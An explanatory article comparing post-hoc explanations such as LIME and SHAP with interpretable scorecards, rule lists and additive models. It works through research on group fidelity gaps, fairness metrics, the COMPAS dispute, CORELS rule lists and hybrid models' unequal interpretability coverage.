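# Interpretable models as a remedy for unreliable and unfair explanations: scorecards, additive models and concept bottleneck models

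## Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and the case for replacing one with the other

Banks, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use predictive models to help decide whom to lend to, detain, treat or investigate. These models turn facts about a person into a number or a label, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A model is interpretable if a person can follow every step from the facts to the prediction by reading the model itself. Scorecards (tables of points) and rule lists (short series of if-then rules) are interpretable. Researchers also count additive models, which sum one curve per input, and concept bottleneck models, which are image networks that must identify human concepts before they predict anything else. A black box is a model that outsiders cannot follow in this way, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret.

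Since the mid-2010s, the usual remedy for a black box has been post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains why a trained model made a given prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against this remedy and proposes using interpretable models from the start wherever a decision seriously affects someone's life. Part of the case concerns fairness, because a wrong explanation can mislead the person it concerns, and wrong explanations can mislead some groups more often than others.

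### A points table and two ways of explaining a black box

In the United States, a lender that turns down a consumer's loan application must send a notice listing the "principal reasons". According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), both the regulation and the purposes of the legislation behind it require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

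Suppose first that the bank uses the following invented scorecard and refuses anyone with 5 points or more.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past 12 months | 3 |
| Owes more than half of the total credit limit | 2 |
| Oldest account is less than two years old | 2 |
| Applied for credit three or more times in the past six months | 1 |
| Same employer for at least five years | −1 |

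The applicant has missed a payment and owes 60% of the limit, and none of the other lines apply. The total is 3 + 2 = 5, so the bank refuses. This sum fully explains the refusal. The applicant can redo it by hand, check whether the bank recorded a payment wrongly, and see that bringing the debt under half the limit would lower the total to 3.

Now suppose the bank uses a neural network. Nobody can tell from the network's internal numbers why it made a decision, so the bank runs an explanation method on it. Two methods are used most often.

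LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small, readable model around a single case. As *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes, the software makes many altered copies of the case, 1,000 in the paper's experiments, and runs the black box on each. It gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original, then fits a linear model to the black box's outputs. The coefficients are the explanation, and they depend on how many copies the analyst makes and how quickly the weight falls with distance from the original.

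SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average one. To find the missed payment's share, SHAP compares the model's output with and without that input, for every combination of the other inputs, and takes a weighted average of the differences. The model cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from a background sample of other people. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that an exact answer for *d* inputs needs 2^(*d*−1) combinations per input. For 16 inputs that is 32,768, so practical versions rely on sampling.

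The scorecard's points table is its decision rule, so it cannot misrepresent how the model decides. LIME fits a second model to the original and reports the second model's coefficients, and SHAP gives each input a share of the output based on how the output changes when inputs are included or removed. Both methods can be useful, but both can be wrong about the original model.

### How an explanation can be wrong

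A wrong explanation of a score can lead a loan applicant to pay off the wrong debt or contest the wrong entry in their credit file, or a judge to trust an unreliable score.

Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race, although race is correlated with both in the data. A surrogate model that does use race could therefore reproduce most of the predictions and yield the false explanation that the original model predicts a person will be arrested because they are black. The opposite error is at least as worrying. A surrogate may identify a harmless input as the reason for a prediction when the original model relies on a protected attribute or a proxy, an input correlated with one. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex or age, for which the law forbids differences or a fairness test checks for them.

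Explanation methods also disagree with each other. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the participating data scientists reported running into conflicting explanations in their daily work. In a recent credit risk example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important inputs across the whole dataset, but the order differed so much that the correlation between the two rankings was not statistically significant. LIME's top input, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. Such differences matter for a notice that lists only the principal reasons, because the order largely determines which reasons are included.

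The same method can give different explanations for the same prediction. Hwang and colleagues trained a neural network on German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants, and used SHAP twice to explain one refusal that the model predicted with high confidence. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, but they also found substantial disagreement between runs across four datasets and several types of model, including for high-confidence predictions. Replacing SHAP's random background sample with a condensed one made the explanations more stable, but they could then differ greatly from those SHAP produced with the full training data as background.

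Testing which explanation is closest to the model may not settle such conflicts, because the tests can conflict too. Shanklin and colleagues examine three standard tests. Sufficiency keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Comprehensiveness removes those inputs and checks whether the prediction falls. Infidelity perturbs the inputs and compares the change that the explanation implies with the change that occurs. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a missed payment or a high debt, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the debt does perfectly on sufficiency, since the debt alone brings a refusal, but fails on comprehensiveness, since the missed payment still brings a refusal when the debt is removed. The paper proves that any two of the three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order, though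 the proof does not show how often this happens in practice. Shanklin and colleagues advise choosing a test by arguing from the setting, for instance from the purpose of a refusal notice.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, an explanation agrees with the model it explains. Developers tend to report it as an average over everybody, but in 2022 two teams working in parallel measured it separately for each group.

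In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs converted into a probability) on each of four datasets. They measured each explanation's fidelity, which is how often its own prediction matched the model's. The table gives their results for LIME in percentage points. The shortfall is the difference between average fidelity and fidelity for the group where it was lowest.

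| Data and predicted outcome | Groups | Shortfall, logistic regression | Shortfall, neural network | Mean difference between groups, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records: income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Law students: passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 2.0 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Intensive-care patients: death | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Defendants: reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

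Overall fidelity was above 85% throughout, so anyone checking only the usual average would have missed the gap among the law students. The gaps were small whenever the model being explained was a logistic regression. This gives limited support to the case for interpretable models, because a logistic regression with a handful of inputs hardly needs LIME to explain it.

The worst-served group can be the majority. In the census data, it trails the other group by 20.6 points but the average by only 6.9, which implies that it makes up about two-thirds of the people. Mhasawade and colleagues, using the same data, treated men as the disadvantaged group because their incomes were harder to predict.

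SHAP showed no gaps in this experiment when it used every input, because its shares add up to the model's output by construction. Gaps appeared when the team cut the explanation down to fewer inputs, which is how people usually read one. They also appeared when a single simple model stood in for the whole black box, with shortfalls of up to 13.5 points. For the intensive-care patients, the team also compared rankings using the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a patient who dies, above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A small decision tree followed the black box's ranking less well for one sex than for the other, by 8.1 points of AUC, while the black box's own AUC differed between the sexes by only 3.6 points.

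The remedies that Balagopalan and colleagues tried worked in some cases. Refitting LIME with extra weight on the cases it had got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets, but not on the one about defendants. Making the black box itself fairer usually helped, but in the law school data the fairer model predicted that more than 99% of students would pass, which left little to explain. The team also simulated an admissions officer who relies on explained predictions, and estimated that the gap alone would cause more than 200 wrong decisions a year among some 60,000 applicants. This figure only illustrates the possible scale, because the simulation borrowed its assumptions about human reliance from a study of a different task.

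Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared explanations between sexes in German Credit and a dataset of student grades, and between races in COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants. Besides fidelity, they measured whether explanations were stable, repeatable and short. Of 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference between groups, while chance alone would produce about eight. On their main fidelity measure, 11 of 36 comparisons showed a significant difference, and seven of those 11 involved neural networks.

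SHAP was among the methods with the most frequent gaps here. This is compatible with the other team's zeros because the two teams measured different things. Dai and colleagues added noise to every input outside the explanation's top five and recorded how far the prediction moved. An explanation can add up perfectly and still leave inputs that matter out of its top five. This second measure fits the situation of a refused applicant who receives a short list of reasons.

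Later work has found the gaps again. In the census data, Mhasawade and colleagues tested LIME on equal numbers of men and women and measured average differences of 4.6 to 7.8 points between them. These were well below the earlier 20.6 but present for both kinds of model. Their simulations are more informative because they could vary one cause at a time. Shrinking a group's share of the training data had little effect, with gaps of 1.6 points at most. The gaps were much larger when the relationship between an input and the outcome differed between groups, reaching 27.6 points for neural networks, and they were worse when the network had no access to the group label. Removing the protected attribute from a model, a common first step towards fairness, can therefore make its explanations less faithful for one group.

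Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, ran the test on text, using five small language models and six explanation methods. Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female inputs, and 54.8% showed one of considerable size. These shares are not comparable with the 18.5% from 2022, because Dai and colleagues compared five averages per group, while the language-model study compared scores for individual sentences, and larger samples pick up smaller differences. In two of the four test sets, the task was also to identify gender itself, so the gendered words were bound to matter. The gaps were less frequent, but still present, on a text version of the COMPAS records. Other work measures whether explanations match the reasons people would give, although an explanation that seems plausible to people can still misdescribe the model.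 *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports that training a model to suppress demographic information and follow human reasons narrows the group differences in that match.

The experiments show that explanation fidelity differs between groups, and that the gap is largest for complex models whose inputs mean different things for different groups. The size of the gap varies widely with the dataset and the measure, and none of the studies observed its effect on actual applicants.

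### Can a post-hoc explanation certify that a model is fair?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, concluding that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". By procedural fairness they mean fairness in how a model reaches its decisions, as distinct from fairness in the outcomes. The research they survey shows, among other things, that the owner of a discriminatory model can make its explanations hide the discrimination.

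Their definition compares people who are alike in every respect relevant to the task, written *x*, and who differ only in their protected attribute *A*. Explanations *E* are fair if their distribution is the same for both groups:

P(*E* | *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*E* | *x*, *A* = *b*)

The argument is that an explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can draw only on the cases it tests. Two models can give identical answers on all of those cases and different answers elsewhere. If one is fair and the other is not, the method will produce the same explanations for both, so an explanation that reveals no unfairness cannot show which model the bank is using.

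The logic holds, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn. It applies to methods that only query a model, not to post-hoc methods that read the model's internal gradients. Any audit that works by submitting test cases has the same weakness, so the problem is not specific to explanations. An inspector who has the model file and can confirm that the bank uses it is in a better position, even if the model is a neural network. A published scorecard gives the public the same advantage, provided they can confirm that the bank uses it.

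The paper also rates types of model against five requirements for fair explanation, and gives scorecards and concept bottleneck models a "Yes" on four. Its key defines "Yes" as meaning that the design allows the requirement to be met. The paper doesn't prove these ratings, and the invented scorecard above shows that they guarantee little. One requirement is that moving from refusal to approval should take about the same effort for each group. If recent immigrants tend to have new accounts, then even when the bank prints the table clearly, its third line makes approval harder for them to get.

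There is firmer support for the related, narrower claim that a single explanation of a single refusal reveals very little about a complex model, unless the developer also vouches for something about the model's simplicity or stability. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) measure what an explanation adds to what the recipient already knows. They compare all the models that would have given this applicant this prediction with the subset that would also have given this explanation. The explanation is informative if the subset is less complex, in a precise sense from learning theory. They prove that SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, and that gradients and counterfactuals ("with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified") are not informative about smooth functions in general. SHAP becomes informative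 if the recipient also knows that the tree is shallow, and a gradient explanation becomes informative if it comes with an assurance that it holds for similar applicants too. These results leave room for better post-hoc methods, which the 2026 survey all but rules out.

### The argument for replacement

Rudin's argument reached print before most of this evidence, and it does not depend on group differences. It has several premises, of unequal strength.

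The first is that accuracy does not have to suffer. When the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as prior arrests or missed payments, simple and complex models often perform about equally well after careful data preparation. Rudin's main illustration is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data and improved the predictions by more than that. Rudin adds that she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a black box. This is an experienced practitioner's testimony, and it does not settle whether other problems require one.

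The next claim is that explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that agreed with the black box everywhere would be an equivalent model that people can read, making the black box unnecessary. If the black box is still needed, the explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the recipient cannot tell which. The fidelity-gap studies strengthen this objection, because the wrong explanations may fall mostly on one group. The argument applies best to a simple model that stands in for the whole black box, and less well to SHAP, whose shares match the output exactly for the case at hand.

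A further premise is that even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows an image in which the regions highlighted to explain the label "Siberian husky" look essentially the same as those for "transverse flute". The highlighting shows which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them. Similarly, a list of SHAP shares ranks the inputs without showing how they combine or where the threshold lies.

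Two of the premises concern how people use the models. A judge often knows things that are not in the database, such as how serious an offence was, but cannot tell how to combine them with a score without knowing what the score already includes. Complicated models also make clerical errors more likely. If a form has 130 entries and clerks get 1% of them wrong at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Errors are much less likely when a model has only three inputs.

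Rudin derives two possible rules from these premises. The stricter rule would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Rudin acknowledges that there are obstacles, because interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and companies that sell secret scores would lose income.

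For testing against real cases, the argument divides into three claims:

1. The explanation is faithful, because what people read is what the model computes.
2. Accuracy need not fall.
3. Fairness becomes easier to secure.

The faithfulness claim is true by construction for a five-line points table, but less certain for a concept bottleneck model, in which a neural network decides whether each concept is present. The accuracy claim has to be tested on each problem separately. The fairness claim has the least support of the three. Rudin writes only that with an interpretable model "it can be much easier to detect and debate possible bias". Someone still has to decide what counts as bias and remove it.

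### Measuring fairness between groups

There are several competing measures for that last purpose. The following invented counts show a bank's decisions for two groups of 100 applicants each. In this example, the bank can later learn who would have repaid, though a real bank cannot learn this about the people it refused.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused | 16 | 32 |
| Would default, approved | 4 | 8 |
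| Would repay, refused | 8 | 16 |
| Would repay, approved | 72 | 44 |

In this example, flagging someone means refusing them. The simplest test is whether the bank flags both groups at the same rate, which researchers call demographic or statistical parity. The bank fails this test because it refuses 24% of group A and 48% of group B.

The disparate impact ratio expresses the same comparison as one number, the worse-off group's rate of good outcomes divided by the better-off group's. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1. Here the approval rates are 52% and 76%, so the ratio is 0.68.

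The false positive rate is the share of people who are flagged among those who should not be. In group A, 80 people would repay, and the bank refuses 8 of them, or 10%. In group B, 60 people would repay, and the bank refuses 16 of them, or 27%. A reliable borrower is therefore more than twice as likely to be refused in group B as in group A.

The false discovery rate is the share of the people the bank flagged who were flagged in error. It is one-third in both groups, with 8 of 24 in group A and 16 of 48 in group B. The bank therefore treats the groups alike on this measure, and it also catches 80% of future defaulters in each.

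The bank can therefore cite equal false discovery rates while a refused applicant from group B cites unequal false positive rates, and both are correct. The conflict arises because 40% of group B would default, compared with 20% of group A. Popoola and Sheppard summarise a family of theorems showing that several standard fairness criteria cannot all hold when such underlying rates differ. If the bank cut group B's false positive rate to 10% and still caught the same defaulters, it would wrongly refuse 6 people instead of 16. Its false discovery rate for group B would then be 16% (6 of 38 refusals), compared with 33% for group A.

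## COMPAS and the short rules that match its accuracy

In 2016, a well-known dispute over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) resembled the one in the bank example, with one side citing equal false discovery rates and the other unequal false positive rates. American courts use COMPAS scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells the score and keeps its formula secret. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS had been used to assess more than one million offenders since 1998.

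The score draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire. Many concern age and criminal record, but others cover whether a parent ever went to prison or how often the person has barely enough money to get by. The software combines groups of answers into subscales, such as "history of violence", and converts a weighted sum of subscales and ages into a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

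### ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's reply

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal charges. The experiments on explanation fidelity used these "COMPAS" records. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and compared the results by race.

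| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged again within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Scored medium or high, among those not charged again (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored low, among those charged again (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Charged again, among those scored medium or high | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased, because black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged. Northpointe replied that a medium or high score meant about the same risk of reoffending for black defendants (63%) as for white defendants (59%), and that this was the right test of fairness.

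A score is calibrated between groups if the same score means the same risk in each. When the groups' base rates differ (here, the shares charged again), an imperfect score cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates. The proof is short if one expresses risk as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. By Bayes' rule, within any group:

odds of a new charge among the flagged = odds of a new charge in the whole group × (share of reoffenders flagged ÷ false positive rate)

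For black defendants, this gives (51.4 ÷ 48.6) × (72.0 ÷ 44.9) = 1.70, which is a 63% chance. If two groups have the same error rates, the second factor is the same for both, so a flag means a higher risk in the group with the higher base odds. The risks are equal only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. If COMPAS had made errors about black defendants at the rates it made them about white defendants, a flag would have meant a 70% risk for a black defendant and a 59% risk for a white one. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017) proved a general version of this result for scores with many levels.

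This result applies as much to a published list of three rules as to a secret or complex model, so replacing COMPAS with an interpretable model could not have satisfied both sides.

### Reconstructing a secret score from outside

ProPublica also fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores and found that race carried a large weight even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that this post-hoc explanation of COMPAS was wrong because it assumed that the score falls by the same amount with each year of age.

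Northpointe's documentation describes a straight-line relationship of this kind. Rudin and colleagues checked it by looking at the lowest score at each age. People with these scores mostly had no earlier record, so age should account for nearly all of their score. If the documentation were accurate, the lowest scores would form a straight line, but their decline slows with age. For the underlying general score, the lowest values fall by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. The change is sharper for the separate violence score, where they fall by 0.205 a year up to about age 22 and 0.025 a year after 48.

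A straight line fitted to such a curve underestimates the scores of the youngest defendants. In Broward County, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. A regression can therefore offset part of this error by adding points for race, even if COMPAS adds none.

The team then subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict what remained of each score, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the prediction error by 1.5% to 3%. The team concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are accounted for. The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Race slightly improved the predictions in all eight comparisons, and the team had none of the 12 answers on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse, any of which could be a proxy for race. Criminal history also explained surprisingly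 little of the remainder, so the score may rely heavily on the questions about money and work.

Two groups of outsiders thus drew opposite conclusions from much the same records, and only the company can tell which is right. ProPublica's error rates do not depend on its regression, however, so they hold whatever formula COMPAS uses. Rudin and colleagues object that the rates ignore differences in age and criminal history, but this challenges the choice of fairness test rather than the accuracy of the rates.

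Secrecy also harms individuals more directly. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was refused parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score. Rudin and colleagues also list people with long records and very low violence scores, including one with 40 prior charges and the lowest possible score. They cannot tell whether these scores are errors. With a published formula, anyone who spots a wrong entry can work out what the score should have been. Publishing the formula does not prevent clerical mistakes, though. In California, a typing error in a simple scoring system contributed to the release of a man who then killed a bystander.

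### A rule list with a certificate

Northpointe's customers presumably assumed that a score based on 137 variables would predict better than anything a judge could memorise. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested this assumption on the Broward County records. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), produced this model for predicting a new charge within two years:

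1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Older methods build such lists one rule at a time, taking whichever rule looks best at each step, and cannot tell how far the result falls short of the best possible list. CORELS can, because it accounts for every list that could be built from a fixed set of conditions. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

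*R* = share of people misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

where *λ* is a small penalty for length. With the setting used here, *λ* = 0.005, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects the prediction for more than 0.5% of people.

CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, each combining at most two facts. Since order matters, these conditions can form nearly 1.8 million lists of three rules and about 25 billion lists of five. Checking each list individually would take too long, so the software uses a method called branch and bound to discard whole groups of lists at once.

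The method works because the first matching rule decides, so no later rule can correct a mistake made by the opening rules. The errors of the opening rules, plus the penalty for their number, therefore set a minimum value of *R* for every list that begins with them. Suppose the best list found so far has three rules and misclassifies 34% of people, which gives *R* = 0.34 + 0.015 = 0.355. If two opening rules already misclassify 35% of people, every list that begins with them has an *R* of at least 0.35 + 0.01 = 0.36, so CORELS can discard all of those lists.

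Other shortcuts shrink the search further. The software skips any rule that applies to fewer than 0.5% of people, because such a rule cannot improve accuracy enough to offset its penalty. When several openings contain the same conditions in different orders, the software keeps only the best order. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) explains that the order in which the software explores the lists affects its speed but not the final result, given enough time and memory. When no candidates remain, CORELS has either evaluated or ruled out every possible list, which proves that the best one found is optimal. On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, the software generally found the best list in seconds and finished the proof in about ten minutes.

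The certificate of optimality covers only one set of training records, one set of candidate conditions and one penalty for length. It doesn't guarantee that the list is the most accurate for new defendants, and it doesn't cover fairness.

### Accuracy compared with COMPAS

To measure accuracy on new cases, Angelino and colleagues split 6,907 records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The ten resulting lists differed slightly from the printed one, mainly in their age bands. They averaged 66.5% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Both figures varied by about two percentage points from one test to the next, so the difference is negligible. None of eight other algorithms, including random forests (black boxes that combine many decision trees), did significantly better or worse.

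An even shorter list, using only age and prior offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three priors and for anyone under 25 with two or three. All ten rounds of training produced this list.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a weighted sum of age and prior convictions was "nearly equivalent" to COMPAS. This gives the CORELS result some independent support, because they are unconnected to Rudin, who co-wrote the CORELS paper. The two-feature rule list is about as accurate as the weighted sum and requires no arithmetic.

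However, matching COMPAS is not a high standard. Always predicting "no new charge" would have been right for 54% of the people in these records. Dressel and Farid also found that people recruited online, with little or no expertise in criminal justice, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly identical results, but they found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The Broward County records may contain too little information for any method to be much more than two-thirds accurate. If so, a tie on those records is little evidence of what complex models could do with richer data.

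The comparison also reduces the COMPAS score to a yes-or-no prediction, whereas judges see ten levels of risk. A fairer test would compare how well the models rank people by risk.

### Broward County and Kentucky

Wang, Han and colleagues, including Rudin, ran that test in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020). They used 1,954 of the Broward County records and about 250,000 from Kentucky. In each place, they predicted six kinds of offence over six months and over two years, and used AUC to measure how well each model ranked people.

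The best interpretable model and the best black box had similar AUCs in every comparison. For two-year predictions, the gap was between 0.3 and 1.7 points in Broward County and between 0.7 and 0.9 in Kentucky. The largest gap was 2.6 points, in one of the six-month predictions for Broward County. The best interpretable models also generally beat COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a published points system that many American courts use.

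These results combine models that differ greatly in how easy they are to read. The simplest are scorecards from an algorithm called RiskSLIM, which looks for the best small set of whole-number points. Here are its scorecards for any new offence within two years:

| Broward County | Points | Kentucky | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under | 1 | Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Four or more prior misdemeanour charges | 1 | Three or more prior arrests | 1 |
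| Charged with an offence in the past three years | 1 | Five or more prior arrests | 1 |

In both places, totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 points mean risks of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. Anyone can check such a score, but in Kentucky the scorecard was less accurate than an explainable boosting machine, with an AUC of about 0.71 against about 0.75 for black and white defendants. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that uses many small decision trees to learn a curve for each input. A reader can inspect each curve, but there may be dozens, and no judge could calculate the prediction by hand. The finding that interpretability barely reduces accuracy therefore holds in Kentucky for additive models, but not for the scorecard.

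Models trained in one place predicted less well in the other. When Wang and colleagues trained conventional models on Kentucky records and tested them in Broward County, the AUC for any offence within two years fell by 3.5 to 6 points. In the other direction, it fell by 5.1 to 8.6 points for conventional models and by 4.6 to 12 for interpretable ones. Age may be one reason, since the Broward County scorecard adds a point for youth and the Kentucky scorecard does not use age. The risk of reoffending peaks in the early to mid thirties in Kentucky, but between 18 and 29 in Broward County. Some of the loss may also come from the records, since the team counted only charges that led to conviction in Kentucky but any new charge in Broward County. An interpretable model is not necessarily valid in a new place, but local officials can read it and may notice that its assumptions do not fit.

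The team tested fairness only in Kentucky, because the groups in the Broward County data were too small. It checked calibration and whether the AUC was similar for each group. The scorecard and the boosting machine both passed for black and white defendants and for men and women. The scorecard's AUC differed by 0.3 points between black and white defendants, compared with 2.1 points for the Arnold score. But both models failed for people whose race was recorded as "Other" (2.5% of the records), for whom the scorecard's AUC was 0.62.

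These tests are close to the one Northpointe had chosen. Wang and colleagues did not compare false positive rates, arguing that this requires a subjective decision about whether differences in prior record should count as bias. Their choice is defensible, but it means the models passed tests that did not address ProPublica's objection.

### What the printed rules reveal about age, sex and race

The CORELS list faces that objection. Angelino and colleagues report that the list, like COMPAS, has much higher false positive rates for black than for white defendants. The list does not use race, and when the team offered race as an input, the algorithm never selected it for an optimal list. The difference in error rates comes through age and prior record. Black defendants in the data were younger and had an average of 4.4 prior offences, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

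Even a rule that uses only age can have different false positive rates for black and white defendants. Rudin and colleagues tested one that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, roughly half the gap ProPublica found for COMPAS.

The printed rules also show that men and women are treated differently, which a secret score could hide. The rules predict that a 19-year-old man with no record will reoffend, but that a 19-year-old woman with no record will not. Sex is a protected attribute, and a legislature or court may well object to using it this way. Because the rule is visible, people can also check how much accuracy would be lost by removing sex. The loss would be negligible, since the two-feature list leaves out sex and is still about as accurate as COMPAS.

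Age is harder to give up because it is one of the best predictors of reoffending. Rudin and colleagues doubt whether any useful predictors would remain without age and criminal history. The rules about age will seem unfair to someone who thinks that young people deserve more leniency, but sensible to someone who cares mainly about preventing crime. Publishing the rules lets both argue about the actual model, but it doesn't settle which of them is right.

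The rules also don't reveal whether the records behind them are biased. The models predict new charges or convictions, because nobody has a record of every crime. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but the police catch half of the offenders in one and 80% in the other. The records will show 15 reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and 24 in the second. A model that predicts these records perfectly will rate the second neighbourhood as more dangerous, although people in both offend at the same rate. It will also pass tests of calibration and error rates, because those tests compare its predictions with the same records.

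The problem affects the inputs too, since heavier policing gives people more prior arrests. Arrests are the only input to the Kentucky scorecard. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias there by predicting only charges that led to conviction. This removes some unfounded arrests from the outcome, but it cannot add offences that the police never detected. Critics of risk scores conclude that courts should abandon them. Wang and colleagues reply that judges and sentencing guidelines rely on the same records, so abolishing the scores would not remove the bias. Even a fair score can have unequal effects if judges in some counties follow it more closely than judges in others.

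### Hybrids: rules for some people and a black box for the rest

Some developers use rules only where they work well and leave the remaining cases to a black box. In Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, an example trained on the Broward County records works as follows:

1. If the person has no prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
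2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

This model never gives a readable decision to anyone under 24. Since black defendants in the data tend to be younger, they are more likely to have their decisions made by the random forest. Some groups can therefore check their decisions more often than others, an inequality that neither COMPAS nor a complete rule list has.

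Jabbar Zare and colleagues call the share of a group whose cases the rules decide its interpretability coverage. Interpretability coverage disparity is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest coverage:

disparity = highest group coverage − lowest group coverage

If the rules decide 70% of cases for white defendants, 60% for people of other races and 45% for black defendants, the disparity is 0.25. A disparity of 0 means equal coverage, and 1 means the rules decide every case in one group and none in another. The disparity does not depend on what the rules predict.

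In experiments from May 2026, the team tested four methods of building hybrids on three datasets: 7,214 Broward County records, 48,842 census records used to predict income, and 208,358 survey records used to predict employment. Two of the methods, HyRS and CRL, search for good rules by trial and error. The other two, versions of HybridCORELS, adapt the exact search described above. For each method, the team trained 10,010 models with different settings on resampled data, then kept those whose accuracy was within about 1% of a reference model with similar overall coverage. This collection of nearly equally accurate models approximates a Rashomon set.

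Disparities by age, sex or race appeared in almost every setting, and in several they approached the maximum of 1. They tended to be largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three-quarters of all cases. As the rules decided more cases, disparity rose and then fell or levelled off in 67% to 89% of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute, depending on the method. In the Broward County data, HyRS generally gave black defendants lower coverage than other groups.

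Among equally accurate models with intermediate coverage, many people received a readable rule from some models and a black-box decision from others. Which they got was arbitrary, since it depended on the model the developer chose rather than on anything they had done.

The proposed remedy adds a limit to the two HybridCORELS methods. During the search, the software rejects any set of rules whose coverage differs between groups by more than a chosen amount, which was 5 percentage points in the main experiments. The limit applied to the training data, but it also sharply reduced disparities among new cases. Accuracy stayed about the same overall, falling slightly in some settings and rising slightly in others, though the lists sometimes needed a few more rules.

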